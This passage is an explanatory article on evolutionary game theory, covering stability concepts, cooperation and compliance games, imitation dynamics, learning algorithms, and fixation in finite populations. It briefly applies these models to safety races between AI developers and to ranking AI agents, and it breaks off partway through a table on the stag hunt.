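# How Cooperation and Compliance Spread or Die Out in Populations: Evolutionary Game Dynamics and the Safety Race

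## What does evolutionary game theory study, and what counts as cooperation or compliance?

Evolutionary game theory is a branch of mathematics that describes how behaviours spread through a population or disappear from it when the success of each behaviour depends on what others do. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain how animals fight. Economists, physicists and computer scientists later took it up, and its most studied topic is now cooperation, the question of why anyone keeps helping others or following a rule when people seem to do better by not doing so. More recently, researchers have applied the same models to companies that compete to build AI and could move faster by skimping on safety.

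Evolutionary game theory studies the feedback between the mix of strategies in a population and the payoffs those strategies earn. In classical game theory, a player knows the options, thinks about what the others will do, and picks the one with the highest payoff. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) describes the evolutionary version as replacing that player with a whole population. Each member follows some strategy, without needing to understand the game, and strategies with high payoffs become more common. Because payoffs depend on which strategies the other members follow, every change in the mix changes the payoffs, which changes the mix again.

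### From animal fights to imitation

In many snake species, males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer crash antlers but don't attack when a rival turns and exposes its flank. This restraint is odd, because an animal that fought to kill would presumably win more mates. Around 1970, the accepted explanation was that restraint is good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, doubted this because it seemed to require selection between groups, which they thought was effective only in rather special circumstances. They looked instead for an advantage to the individual animal.

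They programmed five fighting rules into a computer. "Hawk" always uses dangerous tactics. "Mouse" never uses them and runs from any opponent that does. "Bully" attacks but backs down if the opponent keeps fighting back. "Retaliator" fights harmlessly unless attacked, then attacks back. "Prober-Retaliator" behaves much like Retaliator, but occasionally attacks first and keeps attacking if the opponent doesn't fight back. A win earned 60 points and a serious injury subtracted 100, with small adjustments for scratches and for time saved. The computer ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings.

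If nearly every animal is a Hawk, each rule's success depends mostly on how it does against Hawks. Hawks average −19.5 against each other, while Bullies average 4.9 against them and Mice 19.5, so Hawks become less common. Retaliators average 29.0 against each other, and no other rule does better against them. Restraint therefore benefits the individual, so long as the animal hits back when attacked. This result depends on the numbers assumed. If a single dangerous move injures the opponent 90% of the time instead of 10%, striking first does best and a population of Hawks is stable.

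"Success" in this model meant offspring, but the same arithmetic works for other kinds of success. According to Sandholm (2009), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, economists at first took the biology rather literally and imagined agents with genetically fixed behaviour, but soon saw that models of the same form suit people who make and revise decisions. In the replicator equation, the field's standard formula, a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. The equation can describe births and deaths or people copying the successful, and *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) treats it as the result of peers copying one another in an infinitely large population.

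For a deer, payoff means surviving young, but under the second reading it has to be something that everyone wants more of and that can be compared between people, such as money or land. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out that this severely limits the problems one can treat. It is also an open question whether people copy success in the way the equations assume. Traulsen and Glynatsi (2023) warn in *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* that behavioural experiments have found quite different habits of imitation.

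### Equilibrium and the test for stability

A *game* consists of players, the strategies available to them, and the payoff each player gets for every combination of strategies. A *strategy* is a rule for acting, such as "always help" or "do what the other player did last time". A *mixed* strategy chooses between actions at random with fixed probabilities. A *payoff* is what a player gets from a single encounter. *Fitness* is a strategy's average payoff in the current population, so it changes as the mix of strategies in the population changes.

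A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. If everyone in a population plays the same equilibrium strategy, a lone deviator gains nothing but may lose nothing either, so the deviator can survive. In one game from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each player earns 2 if both choose A and 1 otherwise. "Everyone plays B" is a Nash equilibrium because a single A-player among B-players earns 1 like the rest. But if a second A-player appears and the two meet, they each earn 2, and A spreads.

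Maynard Smith and Price closed this gap with the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS. Roughly, it is a strategy that no small group of newcomers can displace once nearly everyone uses it. Write π(A, B) for the payoff to someone playing A against someone playing B. Then A is an ESS if it passes a two-part test against every alternative B:

1. π(A, A) ≥ π(B, A). The newcomer does no better against the residents than the residents do against each other.
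2. If those two payoffs are equal, then π(A, B) > π(B, B). The resident does better against the newcomer than newcomers do against each other.

Part 1 is the Nash condition, and part 2 deals with ties. Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS while remarking that Mouse does equally well against it, but Retaliator doesn't meet the formal definition on the next page of their paper. Part 2 requires Retaliator to score higher against a Mouse than a Mouse does. Mice and Retaliators never attack each other, so every pairing of the two types averages 29.0 and Retaliator only ties. It is therefore only what Sandholm calls neutrally stable, and Mice can drift in by chance. This drift matters because Prober-Retaliators score 56.7 against a Mouse. Maynard Smith and Price calculated that once Mice exceed 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliator replaces Retaliator as the most common type.

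Stability in this sense is also only stability against *small* invasions. A large enough group of newcomers may still take over.

### The games

In this literature, *cooperating* means doing something that benefits others at a loss or risk to oneself, and *defecting* means declining to do so. Three two-player games cover most of what can happen. The table gives "your" payoff in each game, first in letters and then in numbers.

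| You / the other player | Donation game (b = 3, c = 1) | Stag hunt (s = 3, h = 1) | Snowdrift game (b = 3, c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate / cooperate | b − c = 2 | s = 3 | b − c/2 = 2.5 |
| cooperate / defect | −c = −1 | 0 | b − c = 2 |
| defect / cooperate | b = 3 | h = 1 | b = 3 |
| defect / defect | 0 | h = 1 | 0 |

The **donation game** is the simplest form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) uses it as the standard game between cooperators and defectors. A cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b, where b is larger than c. A player earns c more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium and the only evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), even though two cooperators earn b − c each and two defectors earn nothing.

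In the **stag hunt**, defecting means hunting hare, which brings in h for certain. Hunting stag brings in a larger amount, s, but only if the partner joins in. The best choice is to do what the other player does, so all-stag and all-hare are both evolutionarily stable. Stag has the higher payoff once the share of stag hunters exceeds h/s, one third with these numbers, so which state a population reaches depends on where it starts. Mathematicians call this *bistability*. The strategy with the higher payoff when half the population plays each is *risk-dominant*. Stag is risk-dominant if s is more than twice h, and hare is if s is less than twice h. The safe option can therefore be risk-dominant even though everyone would get more if they all hunted stag.

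In the **snowdrift game**, two drivers are stuck behind the same drift. Clearing the road is worth b to each of them, and the work costs c, which they split if both shovel. Each driver does best to stay in the car if the other shovels, and to shovel if the other doesn't. Each behaviour therefore pays better than the other when it is rare, and the population settles at a mix. When b = 3c, 80% shovel. The payoffs rank in the same order as in Hawk–Dove, the textbook version of the animal contest, where two animals dispute a resource and injury costs more than the resource is worth.

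Some problems involve more than two parties. In the **public goods game**, each member of a group of n can put an amount c into a pot, and someone multiplies the pot by r and shares it equally among all members, whether they paid or not. If k of the *other* members contribute, then, following the formulas in *Investment preference promotes cooperation in spatial public goods game*, your payoff is

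- rc(k + 1)/n − c if you contribute,
- rck/n if you don't.

Contributing changes a player's payoff by rc/n − c, whatever k is. With five players (n = 5) and a threefold multiplier (r = 3), each unit you put in brings you back 0.6. When r lies between 1 and n, contributing always loses the contributor money even though the group as a whole gains, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players.

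Plenty of joint projects yield nothing until enough people join. *Beneficial laggards*, a study of such thresholds, has a group hunt that feeds everyone if at least T members take part and nobody if fewer do, while those who took part bear the cost either way. The **collective-risk game** turns the prize into a danger. Each member starts with an endowment E and may give up c of it to prevent a disaster. If at least T members contribute, everyone keeps what they have left. If not, everyone loses it with probability p. Your expected payoff is thus

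- E − c or E if the group reaches the threshold, depending on whether you contributed,
- (1 − p)(E − c) or (1 − p)E if it doesn't.

A player's contribution is decisive only when exactly T − 1 others contribute, and the player is then better off contributing if pE > c. Suppose E is 10, c is 2 and T is 3. At a 90% risk, a decisive player keeps 8 by contributing and expects 1 by refusing, so there are two kinds of equilibrium, one with exactly three contributors and one with none. At a 10% risk, even a decisive player is better off refusing.

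### Compliance

*Compliance* means following a rule or safety standard at some personal sacrifice. It can be treated as cooperation and modeled with the donation game when a violator can benefit from the complier's effort, but not when the violator ruins that effort.

Two oyster growers share a bay, and a rule requires both to disinfect their gear. Disinfecting costs a grower 1, and an infected bed costs its owner 3. In one version of this example, currents carry disease from each grower's dirty gear only to the neighbour's bed. In the other, disease from any dirty gear reaches both beds.

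| You / your neighbour | Disease reaches only the neighbour's bed | Disease reaches the whole bay |
|---|---|---|
| comply / comply | −1 | −1 |
| comply / violate | −4 | −4 |
| violate / comply | 0 | −3 |
| violate / violate | −3 | −3 |

When disease spreads only to the neighbour, violating raises your payoff by 1 and lowers your neighbour's by 3, and your neighbour's clean gear still protects you. Adding 3 to every number in that column gives the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, without changing how the strategies compare. When disease reaches the whole bay, a single violation makes the other grower's disinfecting useless, and both lose a crop. Adding 4 to every number gives the stag hunt with s = 3 and h = 1. A grower in the first bay has a reason to violate even when sure that the neighbour will comply, while a grower in the second would violate only for fear that the neighbour will.

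The second pair of growers needs a credible assurance, perhaps just a look at each other's equipment. The first pair needs something that changes the payoffs, such as punishment. In a model from *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, cooperators also punish defectors. If the full punishment, v, is smaller than the cost of cooperating, c, cooperation never lasts. If v is larger than c, cooperation lasts once cooperators are common enough, so punishment can give a Prisoner's Dilemma the two stable outcomes of a stag hunt.

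### Best, spreading, and good for the group

Saying that a strategy "wins" can mean that it is the best choice for an individual, that it spreads, or that it makes the population better off. In the donation game, if a share x of the population cooperates and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, cooperators average a payoff of bx − c and defectors average bx. Defection is therefore the best choice for each individual and it spreads, but as it spreads, the population's average payoff, (b − c)x, falls to zero.

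The best strategy also doesn't always spread. A strategy that nobody uses can't spread by copying, however high its payoff would be, so a population of only cooperators stays that way until someone tries defecting. In the stag hunt, an individual's best choice is roughly whatever most others are doing, though the exact share needed depends on the payoffs. A population can therefore get stuck hunting hare, although every member is choosing sensibly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that under some plausible learning rules, a strategy can survive even though another does better in every possible situation.

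Stability is also a poor guide to welfare. The stable mix in the snowdrift game gives an average payoff of 2.4, slightly less than the 2.5 drivers would get if they all shovelled. In Maynard Smith and Price's model, by contrast, limited fighting benefited both the individual and the species, which is why the older explanation had looked so convincing.

The usual measure of welfare, *social welfare*, is the average payoff of the population playing the game, so it excludes people who are affected by the game but don't play it. For example, firms that stick to a price-fixing agreement are cooperating with each other in the same sense as players in the donation game. This raises the firms' average payoff, but that average excludes their customers.

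## How does imitation change a large population?

Suppose that everyone in a large population occasionally looks at one other person, picked at random, and may copy that person's strategy if it earned more. They are more likely to copy when the difference in payoff is larger. This rule produces the replicator equation.

### From copying to an equation

Let x be the share of cooperators, and let f_C and f_D be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The population is *well-mixed*, meaning everyone is equally likely to meet and copy everyone else. Only a meeting between people with different strategies can change x. The chance that a defector looks at a cooperator is x(1 − x), and so is the chance that a cooperator looks at a defector.

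If cooperators earn more, defectors switch at the rate k·x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D), where k converts payoffs into probabilities, and no cooperator switches. If defectors earn more, cooperators switch at the rate k·x(1 − x)(f_D − f_C), and no defector does. Both cases give the same formula for the change in x, and a suitable unit of time makes k equal to 1:

x′ = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

Here x′ is the rate at which x changes. The factor x(1 − x) is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when either strategy is missing, so a strategy spreads slowly when there are few people to copy it from or few left to convert.

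Imitation can produce the replicator equation even when people don't know anyone's average payoff. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* derives it for people who compare only what each earned in a single encounter. Those earnings depend partly on luck, but the luck averages out because the chance of copying is proportional to the difference in earnings. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, reached the same equation from a rule under which people sometimes copy someone who did worse. They also simulated finite populations playing the donation game and found that doubling the population roughly halved the average deviation from the equation. In a small population, either strategy can take over completely by chance, which the equation leaves out.

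Another popular rule is the *Fermi rule*, which takes its name from a formula in physics. A person playing A who looks at a person playing B switches to B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(f_B − f_A)))

The number β is the *selection intensity*. At β = 0, people ignore payoffs and copy half the time. At β = 1, they copy someone who earns 1 more than they do with probability 73%, and someone who earns 1 less with probability 27%. When β is very large, they almost always copy someone who earns more and almost never copy someone who earns less.

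Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, worked out what this rule does to a large population. If a defector who looks at a cooperator switches with probability p, then a cooperator who looks at a defector switches with probability 1 − p. The difference between the two is 2p − 1, which equals tanh(β(f_C − f_D)/2), so

x′ = x(1 − x) tanh(β(f_C − f_D)/2)

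The tanh function is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that has the same sign as its argument and is zero only at zero. The population therefore moves in the same direction as under the replicator equation and has the same rest points, but it moves at a different speed. When payoff differences are small, tanh(z) is nearly z, so the population approximately follows the replicator equation, only more slowly. When they are large, the curve flattens, and a difference of 100 has hardly more effect than a difference of 10.

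### One winner, a tipping point or a mixture

In a two-player game, f_C − f_D is a straight-line function of x, so it crosses zero at most once unless the two strategies always have equal payoffs. The three basic games cover the few possibilities this leaves. "Cooperating" means hunting stag in the stag hunt and shovelling in the snowdrift game.

| Game | f_C − f_D | Where the population ends up |
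|---|---|---|
| Donation game (b = 3, c = 1) | −1 | all defect |
| Stag hunt (s = 3, h = 1) | 3x − 1 | all hunt stag if x starts above 1/3, all hunt hare if below |
| Snowdrift game (b = 3, c = 1) | 2 − 2.5x | 80% shovel |

In the donation game, cooperators always earn 1 less than defectors. Raising the benefit from 3 to 1,000 wouldn't save cooperation, since both types receive the extra benefit equally. If 99% of the population cooperates at the start, 50% cooperates after 4.6 units of time and 1% after 9.2. Cooperators earn 1.97 at the start, but by the end even defectors earn only 0.03. This happens even though everyone who switches is copying someone better off, because each switch raises the switcher's payoff by 1 and lowers someone else's by 3, and the copying rule depends only on the switcher's gain.

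The stag hunt has a *tipping point* at one third, above which stag hunting spreads and below which it declines. At 30% stag hunters, x′ is −0.021; at 40% it is +0.048. A temporary campaign that raises the share from 30% to 40% is therefore enough, because imitation keeps spreading stag hunting after the campaign ends. In the donation game, the same campaign only delays the decline of cooperation. On a coast with many bays, disinfecting would spread among oyster growers whose beds all share any infection once more than a third of them did it, but would die out among growers who infect only their neighbours.

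The tipping point depends on the payoffs, and it rises to two thirds if hares are worth 2 instead of 1. In *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, Traulsen and Hauert (2008) call a strategy risk-dominant if it wins from the larger range of starting points. Raising the value of hares to 2 therefore makes hare hunting risk-dominant and harder to leave.

In the snowdrift game, the share of shovellers rises if it starts at 50% and falls if it starts at 90%. At 80%, both types earn the same, so no one has a reason to copy the other type.

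Games in larger groups can have both a tipping point and a stable mixture. Suppose random groups of five play the collective-risk game with the earlier numbers (an endowment of 10, a contribution of 2, a threshold of three contributors and a 90% risk of disaster). If fewer than about 7% of the population contribute at the start, contributing dies out because a contributor almost never finds two others. If more do, the share climbs to about 75% and stays there, because above that level so many groups would reach the threshold without an extra contributor that people do better by not contributing.

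With three strategies, a population may never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, Paper spreads when most players use Rock, then Scissors spreads, and then Rock returns. Under the replicator equation, if a win adds as many points as a loss takes away, the population circles the even mix of strategies forever. How people copy one another affects such cycles. For a cyclic game between two populations, *Coevolutionary Dynamics* shows that pairwise copying keeps very large populations circling, while reproduction in proportion to fitness makes them spiral in to the mixed equilibrium.

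### What depends on the revision rule

A *revision rule* specifies how people change strategy. Experiments are needed to find out which rule people actually follow, but the choice of rule affects more than the speed of change. The table compares several rules in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, starting from a large majority of cooperators.

| Rule | How a person revises | Can a lost strategy return? | What happens to cooperation |
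|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional copying | copies one better-off person, with a chance proportional to the payoff difference | no | dies out |
| Fermi rule | copies one person, with a chance that rises smoothly with the difference | no | dies out |
| Best response | switches to whatever pays best now | yes | dies out |
| Logit choice (β = 1) | usually picks what pays best now, with errors | yes | settles at 27% |
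| Conformist copying | meets three people and considers the majority's strategy | no | can take over |

Since imitators can't bring back a lost strategy, x = 0 and x = 1 are always rest points under pure imitation. People who choose best responses, by contrast, would start defecting at once in a population of only cooperators.

*Logit choice* uses the same formula as the Fermi rule, but for choosing between strategies. A person cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(f_C − f_D))), whether or not anyone else does. In the donation game, this probability is 27% at β = 1 and 0.7% at β = 5. People cooperate here by mistake, so they would cooperate less if they chose more carefully.

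*Why Imitate, and If So, How?* (Schlag, 1998) gives a reason to copy in proportion to the payoff difference, based on how little people often know. In its model, a person chooses repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs, sees what one other person chose and earned, and remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules that never lower the expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the odds attached to each option. Some rules, such as never switching, meet this condition trivially. The best of the others is to copy only people who did better, with a probability proportional to how much better they did. The proof requires known upper and lower limits on payoffs, since otherwise the proportional rule could give a probability above 1.

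The simpler rule of always copying whoever did better fails this test. Suppose a careful method always earns 5, while a careless one earns 6 four times out of five and nothing the fifth time, which averages 4.8. A careful person who looks at a careless one sees a higher payoff 80% of the time and switches. A careless person who looks at a careful one switches only 20% of the time, so carelessness spreads. Under the proportional rule, the chance of switching also depends on the size of the payoff gap. Careful people then switch at a rate proportional to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and careless people at a rate proportional to 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the careful method spreads.

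The Fermi rule has a milder form of the same weakness. Its rest points match those of the replicator equation only if people compare average payoffs. If they compare single encounters, the tipping point in the stag hunt rises from 33% when β is close to zero to 38% at β = 1, and approaches 50% as β grows. A successful stag hunter beats a hare hunter by 2 and an unsuccessful one loses by 1, but at high β the size of the difference hardly affects the chance of copying.

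Schlag's main argument concerns payoffs that don't depend on what other people choose. When payoffs do depend on others' choices, as in the donation game, an imitation rule that is sensible for each person can still lead everyone to defect.

### When inferior strategies survive

One strategy *strictly dominates* another if it has a higher payoff whatever the rest of the population does, as defecting does in the donation game. Proportional copying always eliminates a dominated strategy if the better one is present from the start, because the ratio between the two keeps shifting toward the better one. In *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) proved that a broad class of other reasonable rules can let dominated strategies survive.

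Their theorem covers every rule for changing strategies that meets four conditions. Behaviour must change smoothly as payoffs and the population change, strategies with higher payoffs must tend to grow faster, and the population must come to rest only at a Nash equilibrium. Some people must also take up the best strategy when nobody is using it, which excludes pure imitation. For every such rule, there is some game in which a dominated strategy survives.

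The simplest illustration starts with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1 and a loss scores −2. Hofbauer and Sandholm add a fourth strategy, Twin, which does exactly what Scissors does but always earns a little less. People consider a strategy from the full list and switch with a probability proportional to what they would gain. The population keeps cycling through the strategies, and whenever Scissors is doing well, Twin is doing nearly as well. Some people with poor payoffs consider Twin first and switch to it. They would do better with Scissors, but the extra gain is small, so they are slow to switch again. Twin regularly reaches at least 10% of the population when it earns 0.31 less than Scissors, and still reaches 1% when it earns 0.66 less. Pure imitation would eliminate Twin, but a slightly inferior Twin survives under a mixture of nine parts imitation to one part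 choosing from the list.

Under these rules, a dominated strategy survives only while payoffs keep changing. This is little help to cooperators in the donation game, which has no cycle. The population settles at the game's only Nash equilibrium, where everyone defects.

Under some forms of imitation, dominated strategies can survive. In the standard models, people meet one other person at random, so they consider each strategy in proportion to how common it is. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, let people meet several others before considering a switch. In one of their examples, people who meet someone with their own strategy try once more to find someone with a different one. Anyone who finds a different strategy adopts it with a probability proportional to its payoff. The second try favours rare strategies, so a strategy that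 always earns 80% as much as the only alternative still keeps a third of the population.

Conformist copying favours common strategies instead. Suppose each person meets three others, considers the strategy most of them use, and adopts it with a probability proportional to its payoff. Adding 1 to every payoff in the donation game keeps these probabilities from being negative. Under this rule, cooperation takes over if its starting share is above about 68%, and defection takes over if it is below that. When defectors are rare, they get higher payoffs than cooperators, but few people meet two defectors at once, so few consider defecting. The result depends on people not comparing the majority's payoff with their own. If they adopted only strategies with higher payoffs than their current one, no defector would switch to cooperating.

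### The link to machine learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions and learns to choose those that bring more reward. Some simple learners follow the replicator equation even though they don't copy anyone. In one such learner, x is the probability that the program cooperates instead of the share of cooperators in a population, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. After each round, the program moves the probability of the action it just took a fraction of the way toward 1, in proportion to the reward. It cooperates with probability x, which raises x by an average amount proportional to f_C(1 − x), and defects with probability 1 − x, which lowers x by an average amount proportional to f_D·x. The expected change in x is therefore proportional to x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D). The economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin established that this method, called *cross-learning*, follows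 the replicator equation in the limit of very small steps, as *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) recounts.

*Q-learning* is a more widely known method. The program keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and chooses by the logit formula, with a *temperature* T in place of 1/β. Karl Tuyls and colleagues derived the corresponding equation, which *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (2023) gives for any number of actions. For two it becomes

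x′ = x(1 − x)[f_C − f_D − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

The added term pushes x back toward one half, and the push gets stronger as x moves further from one half. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) interprets the term as mutation in a population, or as exploration by a learner that keeps testing actions other than the one that looks best so far.

Exploration changes the rest points of learning from Nash equilibria to *quantal response equilibria*, in which everyone responds to everyone else's behaviour with logit errors. These approach Nash equilibria as T goes to zero, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026). In the donation game, a learner with T = 1 ends up cooperating 27% of the time, just as under logit choice. In the stag hunt, exploration can remove the tipping point. Two identical learners with T = 0.2 still have two stable outcomes, one mostly stag and one mostly hare,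 but with T = 1 they end up hunting stag about 80% of the time wherever they start.

The equation only partly matches real learning programs. It assumes that the estimates for all actions improve at the same pace, but ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken, so its estimates for rarely used actions lag behind. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning compensates with larger updates for rare actions. In *Mutation-Bias Learning in Games*, Bauer, Alonso and colleagues (2024) instead designed a learner simple enough that they could prove its connection to a replicator equation with mutation. In some experiments with more players or actions, their learners still converged when more complicated algorithms, including frequency-adjusted Q-learning, did not.

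The gap between replicator theory and learning programs is larger when actions have consequences beyond the current round. The basic results concern one-shot games, in which an action brings a payoff and changes nothing else. A program that remembers the last round can learn to cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, so the value of an action depends on what has just happened. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) studies Q-learners with this kind of memory. Replicator theory does not account for rewards that vary with the situation, but the study found that a version with random disturbances still gave useful insight into how often the programs cooperated.

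## What changes when the population is small and copying is noisy?

Under the replicator equation, a lone cooperator among defectors always dies out. In a group of a hundred people who copy by the Fermi rule, a few defectors may copy the cooperator by chance, a few more may copy them, and very occasionally everyone ends up cooperating. Without mutation, every finite population eventually becomes uniform and stays that way, since people then have no other strategy to copy. The useful quantities are therefore the chance of ending in each uniform state and, if mutation keeps bringing lost strategies back, the share of time the population spends in each.

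### One step at a time

Biologists usually work with the *Moran process*, which the statistician Patrick Moran introduced in 1958. The population size, Z, never changes, and each step goes like this:

1. Everyone plays the game with all the others and earns an average payoff π. This gives a fitness of 1 − w + wπ, where w is the selection intensity, a number from 0 to 1.
2. One individual reproduces. The chance of being that individual is proportional to fitness.
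3. The offspring has its parent's strategy and replaces someone at random, however fit that individual was.

At each step of the *Fermi process*, one random person looks at another and applies the Fermi rule to the two people's average payoffs, without anyone having to die.

In both the Moran and Fermi processes, the number of cooperators changes by at most one per step. Suppose that 50 of 100 people cooperate in a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. The average payoff is 0.48 for cooperators and 1.52 for defectors. In the Moran process with w = 0.1, the number of cooperators rises with probability 23.7% and falls with probability 26.3%. In the Fermi process with β = 0.1, these probabilities are 11.9% and 13.1%. The number changes half as often in the Fermi process, but the odds of a rise against a fall are 0.902 to 1 in both, and only these odds affect which strategy takes over. As Traulsen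 and Hauert explain, the two processes give the same results when selection is weak. They differ when it is strong, because fitness in this version of the Moran process can't go below zero, which limits w, while β can be any positive number.

### The chance of taking over

The *fixation probability*, ρ, is the chance that a single newcomer's strategy takes over the whole population. Suppose j people have the newcomer's strategy, and let γ_j be the probability that this number falls in the next step divided by the probability that it rises. Let φ_j be the chance of an eventual takeover from there. One more step can't change that chance on average, which implies

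φ_{j+1} − φ_j = γ_j (φ_j − φ_{j−1})

Each extra convert therefore adds γ_j times as much to the chance of a takeover as the previous one did. The additions must sum to 1, because φ_0 = 0 and φ_Z = 1. The first addition is ρ itself, so

ρ = 1 / (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_{Z−1})

If payoffs have no effect, every γ equals 1, so the denominator equals Z and ρ = 1/Z. Everyone is then equally likely to be the person whose strategy spreads to the whole population. This *neutral* value, 0.01 in a population of 100, is the usual benchmark. Selection favours a newcomer whose chance of taking over is higher than 1/Z.

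Under the Fermi rule, γ_j = exp(−βΔ_j), where Δ_j is the newcomers' average payoff minus the residents'. In the donation game, the size of this difference is the same for every j. With j cooperators among 100 people, a cooperator meets j − 1 other cooperators and earns 3(j − 1)/99 − 1 on average, while a defector meets j and earns 3j/99. The gap is 1 + 3/99 = 1.0303, or c + b/(Z − 1) in general. The second term is there because cooperators can't receive their own help. Since γ is now constant, the denominator is a geometric series and the formula becomes

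ρ = (1 − γ) / (1 − γ^Z)

With β = 0.1, the exponent is 0.10303. For a lone defector, γ = e^(−0.10303) = 0.9021 and γ^100 = 0.00003, so ρ = 0.0979/0.99997 = 0.098. For a lone cooperator, γ = e^(0.10303) = 1.1085 and γ^100 = 29,823, so ρ = 0.1085/29,822, or about 3.6 in a million. The defector's chance of taking over is nearly ten times the neutral value, and the cooperator's is about 1/2,700 of it. Although defecting always gives the higher payoff, about nine in ten lone defectors still disappear.

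Cooperators are at a much smaller disadvantage in small populations. The last column of this table uses the calculation in the next part and assumes that mutation is rare and equally likely in both directions.

| Population size | Neutral chance | One cooperator takes over | One defector takes over | Share of time everyone cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.051 | 0.170 | 23% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.00056 | 0.101 | 0.5% |
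| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0000036 | 0.098 | 0.004% |

Noisier copying has a similar effect. At β = 0.01, a cooperator among 99 defectors takes over with probability 0.0057, more than half the neutral value. But values of β are comparable only between models that measure payoffs the same way. Traulsen and colleagues add up a player's payoffs from all encounters instead of averaging them, which makes selection 99 times as strong at the same β in a population of 100.

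### A chain of uniform populations

If mutation is rare enough, a newcomer's strategy either takes over or vanishes before the next mutation occurs. *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2006) proves that, as the mutation rate approaches zero, the population spends almost all its time in uniform states, where everyone plays the same strategy. Its moves between these states form a *Markov chain*, in which the next state depends only on the present one. The chance of moving from "all play i" to "all play j" is the chance that a j-player appears times the chance that this one player's strategy takes over. Populations with three or more strategies at once are so rare that they don't affect the limit.

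The *stationary distribution* is the share of time the chain spends in each state over the long run. With two strategies and equal mutation rates, each strategy's share is proportional to its fixation probability. In the donation game with 100 people, a switch from full cooperation to full defection is about 27,000 times as likely as the reverse, so the population spends 99.996% of its time in full defection.

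A third strategy can change this completely. Suppose each pair plays the donation game ten times in a row, and some people play *tit-for-tat*: they cooperate in the first round and then do whatever the other player did last. Two tit-for-tat players average 2 per round, like two cooperators. Against a defector, a tit-for-tat player loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, an average of −0.1, while the defector averages 0.3. With Z = 100 and β = 0.1, the fixation formula gives these chances of a takeover:

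| Residents | One defector | One tit-for-tat player | One cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| all defect | – | 0.0269 | 0.0000036 |
| all tit-for-tat | 0.000011 | – | 0.01 |
| all cooperate | 0.0979 | 0.01 | – |

Multiplying each fixation probability by the chance of the corresponding mutation gives the chain's transition probabilities. In the stationary distribution, moves into each state balance moves out of it. If all mutations are equally likely, the population spends 24% of its time in the long run at all-defect, 70% at all-tit-for-tat and 6% at all-cooperate. For all-defect, the rate of moves out is proportional to 0.236 × 0.0269, and the rate of moves in, nearly all from all-cooperate, is proportional to 0.065 × 0.0979. Both products are about 0.006, as the balance requires.

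The population mostly cycles through three strategies. Tit-for-tat replaces defection, unconditional cooperation replaces tit-for-tat by chance because the two behave identically together, and defection then replaces unconditional cooperation. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes the same cycle for 100 players who sometimes make mistakes. In that population, a tit-for-tat player takes over from defectors with probability 0.013. Unconditional cooperators then have a real advantage over tit-for-tat, because one mistake between two tit-for-tat players can start a long series of retaliations.

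The shares also depend on which mutations are common. If defectors switch to tit-for-tat a tenth as often as in the example, the all-defect share rises from 24% to 76%. Fudenberg and Imhof give a similar illustration with ten players and three strategies, each the best reply to itself. If players of the second strategy become a hundred times less likely to deviate, its share rises from 6% to 87%. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) revisited two well-known results about reciprocity and punishment without assuming that every mutation is equally likely. Applied to people, that assumption means that those who experiment are as likely to try a subtle conditional strategy as a crude one. The alternatives García and Traulsen considered reasonable led to less cooperation in both cases.

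In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) analyse races between AI developers with the same kind of chain, also with 100 players and β = 0.1. In each of its three states, all developers follow the same strategy: always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe.

Computer scientists also use the chain to rank AI programs. Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues at DeepMind published this method, *α-Rank*, in 2019. The strategies are trained agents, such as successive versions of a Go program, the payoffs are their results against one another, and α replaces β. An agent's score is its share of the stationary distribution. If agent A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, all by equal margins, each scores one third. A fourth agent that loses to all of them scores close to zero when α is large.

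When players have different roles, such as buyer and seller, α-Rank gives each role its own population. Only one population changes at a time, and its members' payoffs depend on the other populations, which stay fixed. The payoff gap therefore stays constant during a takeover, as in the donation game. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) analysed chains of this kind before α-Rank did.

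### Risk dominance and the one-third rule

In the stag hunt, newcomers of either kind start at a disadvantage. With Z = 100, β = 0.1 and a stag worth 3, the formulas give:

| Value of a hare | Tipping point | One stag hunter takes over | One hare hunter takes over | Share of time all hunt stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
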